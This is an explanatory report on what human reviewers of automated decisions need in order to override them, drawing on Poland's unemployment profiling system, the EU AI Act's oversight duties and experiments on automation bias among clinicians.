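# Competence, time and authority: what human reviewers of automated decisions need in order to disagree

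## What does a reviewer need in order to disagree with a system?

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks a computer system's decisions or recommendations for mistakes. Employment offices, banks, hospitals and welfare agencies all use it. The system may be a machine-learning model or a short list of rules that assign points. Some laws require human review. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. But appointing a reviewer does not ensure that they can disagree with the system. That depends partly on what the reviewer knows and very much on the job, including how many cases arrive in a day, what the screen shows, and how managers treat staff who change results.

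### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Poland's employment offices worked under such an arrangement from 2014 to 2019. In 2012, when the labour ministry began planning it, unemployment was 13.4 per cent and more than two million people had registered as out of work. Places on training and subsidised job schemes were scarce, and the ministry wanted more control over who got them. The offices belonged to local government, so the ministry could not simply give them orders. Instead, it proposed legislation and supplied software.

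Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) compared the resulting algorithm with the law behind it and describe how it worked. An adviser interviewed the client and completed a questionnaire of 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, gender and education, came from existing records, and the adviser picked the other sixteen from fixed lists. A hidden formula gave each answer between 0 and 8 points and added the points under two headings (how far the client was from finding work, and how ready the client was to take it up). It then multiplied the sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries. The software used this to recommend one of three profiles. Clients in profile I got job placement and, where justified, a few other services. Those in profile II had access to the widest range of help but faced sanctions if they failed to cooperate. Those in profile III no longer had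 to look for work but lost access to the regular programmes.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, another study of the Polish system, reports that about one third of clients were given a profile that shut them out of most programmes, and those clients could not appeal. Advisers could help them because they made the final choice of profile, but they changed fewer than 4 per cent of profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*.

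There is little reason to think the system was right often enough to justify a rate that low. The ministry had tuned the formula to produce set proportions, with 60 per cent of the unemployed in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, it did not statistically analyse what clients needed or try to estimate their chances of finding work. Advisers may still have sincerely agreed with many of the profiles, and since nobody knows which profiles were correct, nobody can count the errors advisers let through.

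*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists several obstacles the advisers faced in changing a profile. Their caseloads were excessive, and they had to write a justification if they departed from the recommendation but not if they accepted it. They had little training to help them judge whether a profile was wrong, and the results were presented in a way that made them hard to compare with the client's circumstances. No clear guidelines explained when or how to override. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

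The EDPS bases this account on a single article by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and does not say how common each obstacle was. Research on the advisers broadly supports the account. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) combined several research methods and found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how frontline staff checked the algorithm. She notes that earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human cognition.

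Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some advisers disagreed indirectly, sometimes using the answers they entered to influence the resulting profile. The override rate does not include these cases, so it understates how often advisers disagreed. These cases also suggest that some advisers knew which profile they wanted but preferred not to ask for it openly.

### Reviewers, overseers and overrides

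A *reviewer* checks individual outputs of a decision system and can accept or change them, like the shop assistant who comes over when a supermarket's self-service till reports an unpaid item. An *override* is a decision in a single case that departs from the system's output, such as clearing the alert after looking in the bag and finding nothing wrong. *Overseer* is a broader term for anyone assigned to watch over a system, whether case by case or as a whole. It includes the shift manager who notices that the tills have raised forty false alarms since lunch. A *suspension* takes the whole system out of use, temporarily or permanently, as when the manager closes all the self-service tills and opens the staffed ones.

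*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. An assistant with this bias treats every customer under a red light as a thief and never checks the customers under a green one.

In these terms the Polish advisers were reviewers. They had a formal right to override and no power of suspension.

### Two accounts of effective oversight

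In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) started from the purpose of oversight, which they took to be reducing risk. The group, which included computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, defined an overseer as effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The overseer must have the power to intervene, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. A stop button that does not work gives the overseer no power, and neither does an office that ignores the overseer's decisions. The paper calls these pseudo-options and distinguishes them from options that are real but unattractive.

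The overseer also needs access to relevant information, or epistemic access. They have to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. This knowledge can have gaps as long as it is enough for the task.

Self-control means the overseer can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out. Someone who has not slept may lack it. So may an alert, healthy person who has to watch a fleet of driverless vehicles for hours while nothing happens, because hardly anybody can stay attentive during such a task.

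Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning a wish to reduce risks that takes other people's interests into account. An overseer with racist views could use a working override function to rank applicants of colour lower. That person can disagree with the system but is useless as a safeguard, so effective oversight requires more than the ability to disagree.

The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, in the sense the paper borrows from philosophy. If an organisation withholds the power or the information, its reviewer is therefore not morally responsible for the resulting harm, even if the job description says otherwise. The paper treats legal responsibility as a separate matter.

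Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They reason that being competent means knowing what to do and being able to do it, and that the other conditions already cover both. This definition is tidy but less useful to an organisation, which recruits and trains for competence and has to decide how much of it to pay for.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) extends this work and divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant signs of trouble are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervening depends on both the overseer's capability and the intervention's feasibility. A capable overseer has permission to act, the skill and willingness to do so, and a grasp of the situation. A feasible intervention is available and workable in the circumstances, given how much effort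 it takes, how often it is needed, what it costs and which policies govern it.

Separating capability from feasibility makes the Polish case easier to describe. A well-trained adviser might have been capable of overriding in an office whose caseload and policies made it unfeasible. In Sterz and colleagues' scheme, it is unclear where a manager's ban on overrides belongs. One could say that the adviser still had the power, because the software allowed the change, and merely faced an unattractive option. One could also say that the ban removed the power. The EDPS recasts self-control as "agency" and treats fear of the consequences of overriding as a lack of it. Langer and Sterz have themselves redrawn the scheme. Their summary in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, has three conditions, with power and control merged into one.

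Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects a single report that an AI tool got wrong. A clinical lead, who sees the pattern of errors across many reports, suspends the tool for the affected conditions and informs the vendor.

### Five practical conditions

These schemes can be reduced to five things that an organisation can supply or withhold. The first three are the competence to recognise a wrong output, information about the facts of the case and the grounds for the system's result, and enough time to check that result properly. The fourth is freedom from penalty, so that overriding in good faith does not lead to a reprimand, a missed target or extra paperwork. The fifth is authority, either over the case, which lets the reviewer override the result, or over the system, which lets the reviewer suspend it or force a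 change. US bank supervisors have a term close to authority over the system, "effective challenge", for criticism of a model by people with the standing to get it changed.

| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Helps with the other conditions | Interpreting signs of trouble; skill in intervening | Thin training |
| Information | Epistemic access | Availability and detection of signs | Hidden formula; results hard to assess |
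| Time | Time pressure weakens epistemic access and sometimes power | Effort and frequency of interventions | Excessive caseloads |
| Freedom from penalty | Bears on intentions | Willingness; cost; governing policies | Justification for changes only; disapproving managers |
| Authority over the case | Causal power | Permission to act | Formal right, which some managers blocked |
| Authority over the system | Causal power | Layers above the individual case | None for advisers |

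Both frameworks are conceptual, and neither provides evidence that meeting the conditions leads reviewers to catch more errors. Sterz and colleagues make each condition necessary by definition, and they write that tracing how workplace factors affect the conditions will take considerable empirical research. Gaube and colleagues applied a planning template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise exposed some gaps in oversight, such as a hiring process in which two overseers might each leave the problem to the other, but it did not measure anyone's performance. The later framework also does not independently confirm the earlier one, since it builds on it and Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both. Evidence for each condition has to come from experiments with professionals and from workplaces that record what their reviewers do.

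Poland offers a rough first test, because the advisers lacked several things at once and the effect of each cannot be isolated. The case shows most clearly that authority over the individual decision is not enough, since every adviser had it under the rules and they overrode very few decisions.

The effects of the other conditions have to be inferred from the obstacles advisers faced. If the ministry had halved the caseloads, advisers would have had more time to look at each result, but the results would still have been hard to assess. If it had published the formula and trained everyone to read it, more advisers would have recognised a bad profile, but managers in some offices would still have told them not to change it. Lifting the managers' bans alone would have left advisers free to make changes, though many had little basis for making them, so there would probably have been more overrides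 but not necessarily better ones.

The effect of the justification rule is harder to judge. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must explain themselves may pay closer attention, but may also let a bad output stand if they doubt they could defend changing it. In Poland, only advisers who disagreed with the system had to justify their decision, which makes the second effect more likely.

Two other cases in the EDPS briefing come closer to showing what happens when only one condition is missing. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but whatever its members knew, they had no authority to change how the algorithm was applied. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare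 recipients had reported and issued debt notices. Its staff had, in theory, both the power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice, but management set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees passed notices on without a proper review. The EDPS classifies this as a problem of unfitting intentions. It seems at least as fair to classify it as a problem of penalties, since the employer set the targets.

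A shortage of time or information makes disagreement rarer and less reliable, but rules it out only when the shortage is extreme. Polish advisers changed a small share of profiles even though their conditions were poor in nearly every respect. A glaring mistake may take little time or training to spot, and some offices probably had better managers than others. Sterz and colleagues allow for such cases when they describe effectiveness as a matter of degree.

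Diligence in individual cases cannot replace authority over the system. In 2015 the ministry changed the formula again, to place 70 per cent of the unemployed in profile II and 15 per cent in each of the others. It estimated that the change would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. An adviser could not detect the quota from one client's answers, and could not have undone it by correcting profiles one at a time. The government withdrew the profiling in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the personal data used for it had to be specified in a statute rather than a ministry regulation.

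## What does the EU AI Act require of overseers and their employers?

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024 and amended in July 2026, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. High-risk systems need human oversight. A system can be high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, border control or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

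The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated decision system counts as AI. To count, a system must infer from its inputs how to produce an output. Poland's profiling software used a fixed formula, so it might have fallen outside the Act.

### Providers build, deployers staff

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between a system's *provider* and its *deployer*. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it and is usually the overseer's employer. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is a deployer, while a bank that develops one for its own use has the duties of both roles.

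Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might mark the suspicious area on the image, and the provider might instruct the hospital to have a doctor look at every scan, flagged or not.

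The article also lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

Article 13 also requires the provider to write instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the oversight measures.

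Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to follow the instructions, and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If a provider supplies a working override button but the deployer's staff have no permission to press it, the provider could still have met its own duty, and the deployer would be in breach.

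### Competence, training, authority and support

The Act defines none of these four words, and no court has had to apply them, because the duty does not start until December 2027. "Necessary" most naturally means whatever an overseer needs for the tasks in Article 14, such as understanding, interpreting and overriding the particular system.

On that reading, *competence* includes knowledge of the field as well as of the system. A lender could assign an experienced underwriter who can judge whether an applicant's income is stable and who knows that the model gives lower scores to people with short credit histories. A call-centre agent who can only read the score aloud would not be competent, nor would the analyst who built the model if they had never assessed a loan. The hospital needs somebody who can read a brain scan, but the Act requires no particular qualification, so it is unclear whether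 an emergency doctor with some experience of scans is enough or whether the hospital must assign a radiologist.

*Training* is a separate requirement, so twenty years of experience in radiology do not replace it. The overseer must already be trained when assigned, so a hospital cannot assign a doctor now and train them next spring. A half-hour tour of the software's menus would be weak evidence of compliance if it did not cover the strokes that the software tends to miss. The Act does not prescribe a number of hours, a test or a refresher course, so a hospital that installs a new version must decide for itself whether last year's training is still sufficient.

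*Authority* means, at the least, permission to do what Article 14 requires the system to allow. A loan officer has it if they can approve an applicant the model would reject, but not if they can only add a comment to the file. Rules that require a colleague's agreement are harder to classify. If a junior doctor needs a consultant's signature to depart from the software's result, they share the authority when the consultant is on the ward and looks at the scan. But if the consultant is at home asleep, nobody present has authority and the result stands until morning. The Polish managers who prohibited changes would have struggled to comply with Article 26.

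*Support* is the broadest of the four. It could mean a colleague to consult, technical help when an output looks odd, or a manager who backs a reasonable override. It could also mean time. If a lender gave one officer three hundred files a day, a regulator could argue that the officer lacked the support necessary to check any of them. That argument would be much harder to make if the caseload were too heavy but not impossible.

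### What the Act leaves to the employer

The Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload, and Recitals 73 and 91 give no figure for either. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Recital 91 adds that competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy, but it does not mention support. Recital 73 repeats the words competence, training and authority, and calls for mechanisms, where appropriate, that help an overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene.

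The Act also does not expressly protect reviewers whose employers punish them for overriding automated decisions. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but a loan officer who approves an applicant the system rejected is not reporting a breach. If the officer's manager gives them a lower performance rating for it, they would have to rely on employment law, or argue that an employer who penalises overrides has not really given its staff the authority the Act requires.

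Article 26(3) makes it even harder to argue that the Act requires a particular number of reviewers. It preserves the deployer's freedom "to organise its own resources and activities" when implementing the oversight measures indicated by the provider. An employer could cite this against a regulator who thought it had too few reviewers. But the freedom concerns how a deployer carries out the measures, and the deployer must still have competent people with authority and support. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's other duties under EU and national law.

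Those other duties can be stricter. Article 2 of the Act allows member states to keep or introduce laws that better protect workers' rights where employers use AI, and it allows collective agreements to do the same (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A union of loan officers could try to negotiate a caseload limit, which the Act does not set.

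The provider could also set a limit. If its instructions for the stroke software set a maximum number of scans per doctor per hour, the hospital would have to take appropriate measures to comply. Providers often sell such software as a way to save staff time, so they have little commercial reason to set a limit, although they might do so to avoid blame for missed strokes.

Under Article 26, a financial institution counts as meeting its duty to monitor the system if it follows the internal governance rules in financial services law, but it must still assign suitable overseers.

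### Two people for one biometric match

Article 14(5) is one of the few provisions in the Act that specify how many staff are required. It covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. It does not cover a phone that checks its owner's face, because the phone only confirms a claimed identity.

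A stadium that lawfully compares faces at its gates with a list of banned supporters may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act is less clear about how separate the two checks have to be. The EDPS describes two ways to organise a "four-eyes" check: one person reviews the other's decision, or both judge at the same time without knowing the other's answer, so that neither influences the other. Article 14 does not specify which to use. Under Recital 73, one of the two can be the person operating the system, an automatic log of both checks could be sufficient, and the requirement should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays. The log might therefore look compliant even if two stewards simply pressed "confirm" a second apart.

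The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Police still may not base a decision with adverse legal effects on the system's output alone.

### What changed in 2026

The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept Article 26(2) but weakened Article 4, which covers the AI literacy of staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise the harm it can cause. Under the old version of Article 4, which Osborne Clarke prints alongside the new one, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to take measures "to support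 the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The new wording limits only the obligation in Article 4. Article 26(2) still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, so a lender whose scoring model is high-risk still has to make sure that the loan officers overseeing it understand it. An employee who uses AI to draft letters can learn little from a short course without putting the employer in breach, but if an overseer learns little from their training, the employer should give the oversight job to someone else.

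The amendments also postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26. These now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to product-related systems from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The lender has until December 2027. The hospital has until August 2028 if its stroke software is high-risk as a medical device, but only until December 2027 for any AI it uses to triage emergency patients, because Annex III lists that use.

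Some older systems may be exempt for longer. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the exemption covers systems that were on the market before a cut-off date and lasts until someone significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Guidance and standards so far

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status under the same draft guidelines, which the Commission published in May 2026, because it does not change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 26 by having a loan officer sign every decision. The Act has separate exceptions for systems with a minor role, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, since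 only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The draft leaves the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines, and a document on one of those duties has since followed. On 16 November 2026, in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission invited comments until 15 January 2027 on a questionnaire that certain deployers, including public bodies and lenders that score individuals, must complete before they start using an Annex III system. Article 27 requires these deployers to describe how they will implement human oversight and to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A regulator will therefore be able to see what a lender has planned for its reviewers, though the plan will reveal little about how many files they actually get.

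Technical standards may provide more detail. A system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

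Germany's standards institute, DIN, published a draft of the oversight standard on 7 August 2026 as part 3 of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft has clauses on reaction times, on overload and conflict, and on testing for automation bias. For remote biometric identification, it also covers the independence and competence of the people who check matches. These clauses address a reviewer's daily work much more directly than the wording of Article 26 does. But BSI, the British standards body, describes the document in *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* as primarily intended for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may influence the instructions a hospital receives without determining how many doctors work the night shift.

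National authorities can offer advice until the harmonised standards are ready. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives practical recommendations for this period in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025).

### What the EDPS recommends

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives more attention to working conditions in its September 2025 briefing, the source of the Ofqual and Robodebt cases in this report. The briefing does not interpret the law or state EDPS policy, and employers are not legally required to follow it.

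The EDPS recommends stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours for reviewers, and enough time for the judgements they have to make. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving, for instance, takes less time than deciding whether the driver is committing an offence. Reviewers should not have to fear consequences, explicit or implicit, when they override the system. After a failure, the organisation should examine the alerts, procedures and system design before blaming the person who missed the problem.

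Training should include examples of the system's failures and practice in the steps for correcting them or regaining control. Reviewers should also learn which mistakes matter most. A bank may want its staff to watch for legitimate payments that the system has flagged as fraud, while a hospital may be more worried about cancers the system has missed. Where there is no objectively right answer, reviewers need criteria for a good decision.

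The briefing also recommends regular external audits of the reviewers' work. One audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure is a reason to investigate, but it cannot show whether the officers agreed with the system or deferred to it.

Employers could use much of this advice to work out what "support" means in practice. But it contains no specific figure, and "sufficient time" is about as hard to enforce as "necessary support".

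### Who checks the overseer?

Even well-supported overseers may do the job badly because they lack competence or have incentives to decide wrongly. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, starts from this problem in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and finds that the Act offers little guidance on how to make oversight effective. Laux bases a remedy on democratic theory. Democracies place checks on officials because they do not assume that officials are good and capable.

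The EDPS summarises six principles that Laux derives from this. Organisations should justify in detail why they use a system. People in supervisory roles, such as auditors, should serve limited terms or rotate, so that they do not become too close to the provider or the institution. Several people or bodies should share decisions, as Article 14(5) already requires for biometric matches, and each should have a narrow mandate. People affected should be able to go to court. Organisations should disclose how oversight works in practice, including the results of any tests of it.

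At the lender, a second team with changing members might re-examine a sample of decisions. It could catch an officer who accepts every score or one who overrides scores to help friends. The sample would have to include accepted scores, because checking only overrides would make acceptance the safer choice, as the Polish justification rule did. Laux does not claim that these principles would make AI systems free of risk. The EDPS adds that they may fail where an organisation's unspoken norms are biased, and in that case the second team may well share the first team's bias.

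Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address the causes of the bias, which include the design of the system and the context in which people use it. The deployer controls much of that context. Laux and Ruschemeier also see difficulties in enforcing a duty of awareness, and question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning on the log-in screen, but a loan officer could know the warning and still accept scores without scrutiny.

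One could reply that Article 26 already involves the employer by requiring training and support, although it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to draw on current research and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. The draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias could be a step towards this, since a test can measure what reviewers do as well as what they know. But if the provider runs the test before selling the system, it will learn how its test subjects behave under its own conditions, and the lender's officers may have far more files to review.

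## Does expertise protect reviewers from wrong advice?

Employers who need a competent reviewer usually look for experience in the field, and experience does help. In several experiments where researchers planted wrong advice, experts rejected more of it than novices. But most groups of experts still accepted a good deal of it, and a person's years in the job are a poor guide to how they will work with a particular system.

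Besides knowledge of the field, reviewers need to know how the particular system fails, for example that one program tends to mistake a harmless variation in an artery for an aneurysm. They also need practice at judging cases without the system, because otherwise they have no answer of their own to compare with its output. When a hospital installs new software, a radiologist with thirty years' experience has the medical knowledge and the practice but does not know how the software fails. Five years later, the radiologist may know its failures well but be out of practice at judging cases without it.

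### Experiments with planted errors

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment comparing specialists with other doctors. The researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

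The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Wrong advice made both the radiologists and the other doctors much less accurate. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent got both wrongly advised cases wrong and 28 per cent got both right. Among the other doctors, 42 per cent got both wrong and 17 per cent got both right. These shares imply that radiologists correctly diagnosed about half of the wrongly advised cases and the other doctors about 38 per cent.

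In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared how 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the size of each group of radiologists.

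| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so those cases alone would not have shown any clear benefit from experience. When the supposed AI wrongly suggested a more serious category, the inexperienced readers showed more than three times as much bias towards its suggestion as the very experienced readers (bias scores of 4.0 and 1.2).

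These figures include only five very experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also notes that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product. The columns compare good advice with bad advice, rather than bad advice with no advice. Some of the gap between them therefore comes from correct suggestions helping readers, and some readers would have misread the images shown with bad advice even without any advice.

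*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids that last problem because its nine readers, at three levels of experience, judged brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The sample is tiny, but the pattern resembles the one in mammography, with the clearest protection among the most experienced readers.

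*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation of visits to a family doctor, also shows why studies need to compare doctors' diagnoses with and without AI advice. When doctors could see a wrong AI suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations. When they could not see the wrong suggestion, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47. The difference was not statistically significant. Some cases mislead both doctors and software, so a doctor can reach the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the software's answer.

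Other recent results vary with the task and the people. In a 2026 pilot, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The same paper contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement when they classified images. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which an AI gave a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation. Physicians' accuracy held steady, while that of laypeople fell by about 21 per cent.

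### Why experience does not predict who gains from AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found a reason to doubt that a hospital could simply give the job to its most senior staff, although the results so far suggest it could. They analysed data from 140 radiologists who each read 60 chest X-ray cases, with AI help for some readings but not others. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the truth.

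The AI helped some radiologists and harmed others, with effects on a radiologist's average error ranging from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3. Yu and colleagues used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to predict who would gain more, but this did not work. Those expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points on average, and those expected to gain less improved by 0.09.

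Radiologists' skill did not predict how much they gained from AI either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. Using the same cases for both would have made weaker radiologists appear to gain more from AI, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will probably do better on a second attempt, with or without help. With separate sets, this apparent relationship largely disappeared and was no longer statistically significant.

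This does not contradict the experiments with planted errors, because Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Suppose that in a hundred cases the AI leads a novice to correct ten mistakes and make eight new ones, and an expert to correct three and make one. Both get two more cases right overall, although the expert is much harder to mislead. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* similarly argues that junior doctors benefit most from correct alerts and suffer most from incorrect ones.

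The studies also used different cutoffs for experience. Yu and colleagues split their radiologists at the median, six years. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced and moderately experienced readers did about equally badly when the suggestions were wrong, and only the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years, did better. A six-year cutoff could easily hide an advantage that takes 15 years to develop.

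Expertise may also help mainly with errors that contradict something the reviewer knows. A radiologist will probably notice if software reports a fracture in an intact rib, but may not notice if it overlooks a faint shadow behind the heart, where people also miss things. In the chest X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues found especially large differences between the effects of right and wrong advice in two cases where the abnormality lay in an area that X-ray readers are known to neglect. They did not set out to compare obvious errors with subtle ones, so this explanation is plausible but largely untested.

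Experts differ in how well they resist wrong advice, but it is easy to exaggerate these differences. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, 28 per cent of the radiologists misdiagnosed both of the X-rays that came with wrong advice, and 28 per cent diagnosed both correctly. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, luck alone would put 25 per cent in each group, so these results are weak evidence that some radiologists are gullible and others sceptical. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted who would be misled, as one would expect if much of the variation was chance.

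Reviewers who reject advice more often also don't necessarily judge it better. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, recorded what clinicians did when an AI disagreed with their first diagnosis. Professors of ear medicine accepted the AI's answer in 66 per cent of these cases, and residents in 80 to 84 per cent. When the professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents. The AI was usually right in this study, so most of the professors' rejections did not benefit patients.

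### What training changes

Employers might hope that training will protect reviewers where experience does not. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

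The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service. Doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

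That average includes three cases in which every doctor received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, the loss in those was about twice the average. The course did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison.

Warning people about AI errors helps them resist wrong advice, at least on a simple task. In the 2026 experiment *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified samples of dark and light cells with the help of an AI that gave wrong advice on one type of sample. The error rate on those samples was 13 per cent among people told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, 20 per cent among people told that it was correct 80 per cent of the time, and 29 per cent among people given no information. The message that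 mentioned errors worked better than the equivalent one about correct answers, and it did not make people reject good advice.

In the experiment's second phase, the same groups had error rates of 7, 13 and 19 per cent, so the difference outlasted the first phase. This does not show that it would last through months of routine work. The successful message was also more informative than the usual warning about automation bias, because it included the system's error rate. A loan officer who is told only that people trust computers too much doesn't know whether to expect one bad score in five or one in five hundred.

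Even an error rate does not show a reviewer which kinds of cases a system gets wrong. To teach this, Gaube and colleagues suggest a "calibration phase" in which doctors work through selected test cases that demonstrate a system's strengths and weaknesses. A lender could do the same with past files, for example by showing officers ten applicants whom the model scored too low because their income came from two part-time jobs, mixing these with files it scored correctly, and discussing each answer straight away.

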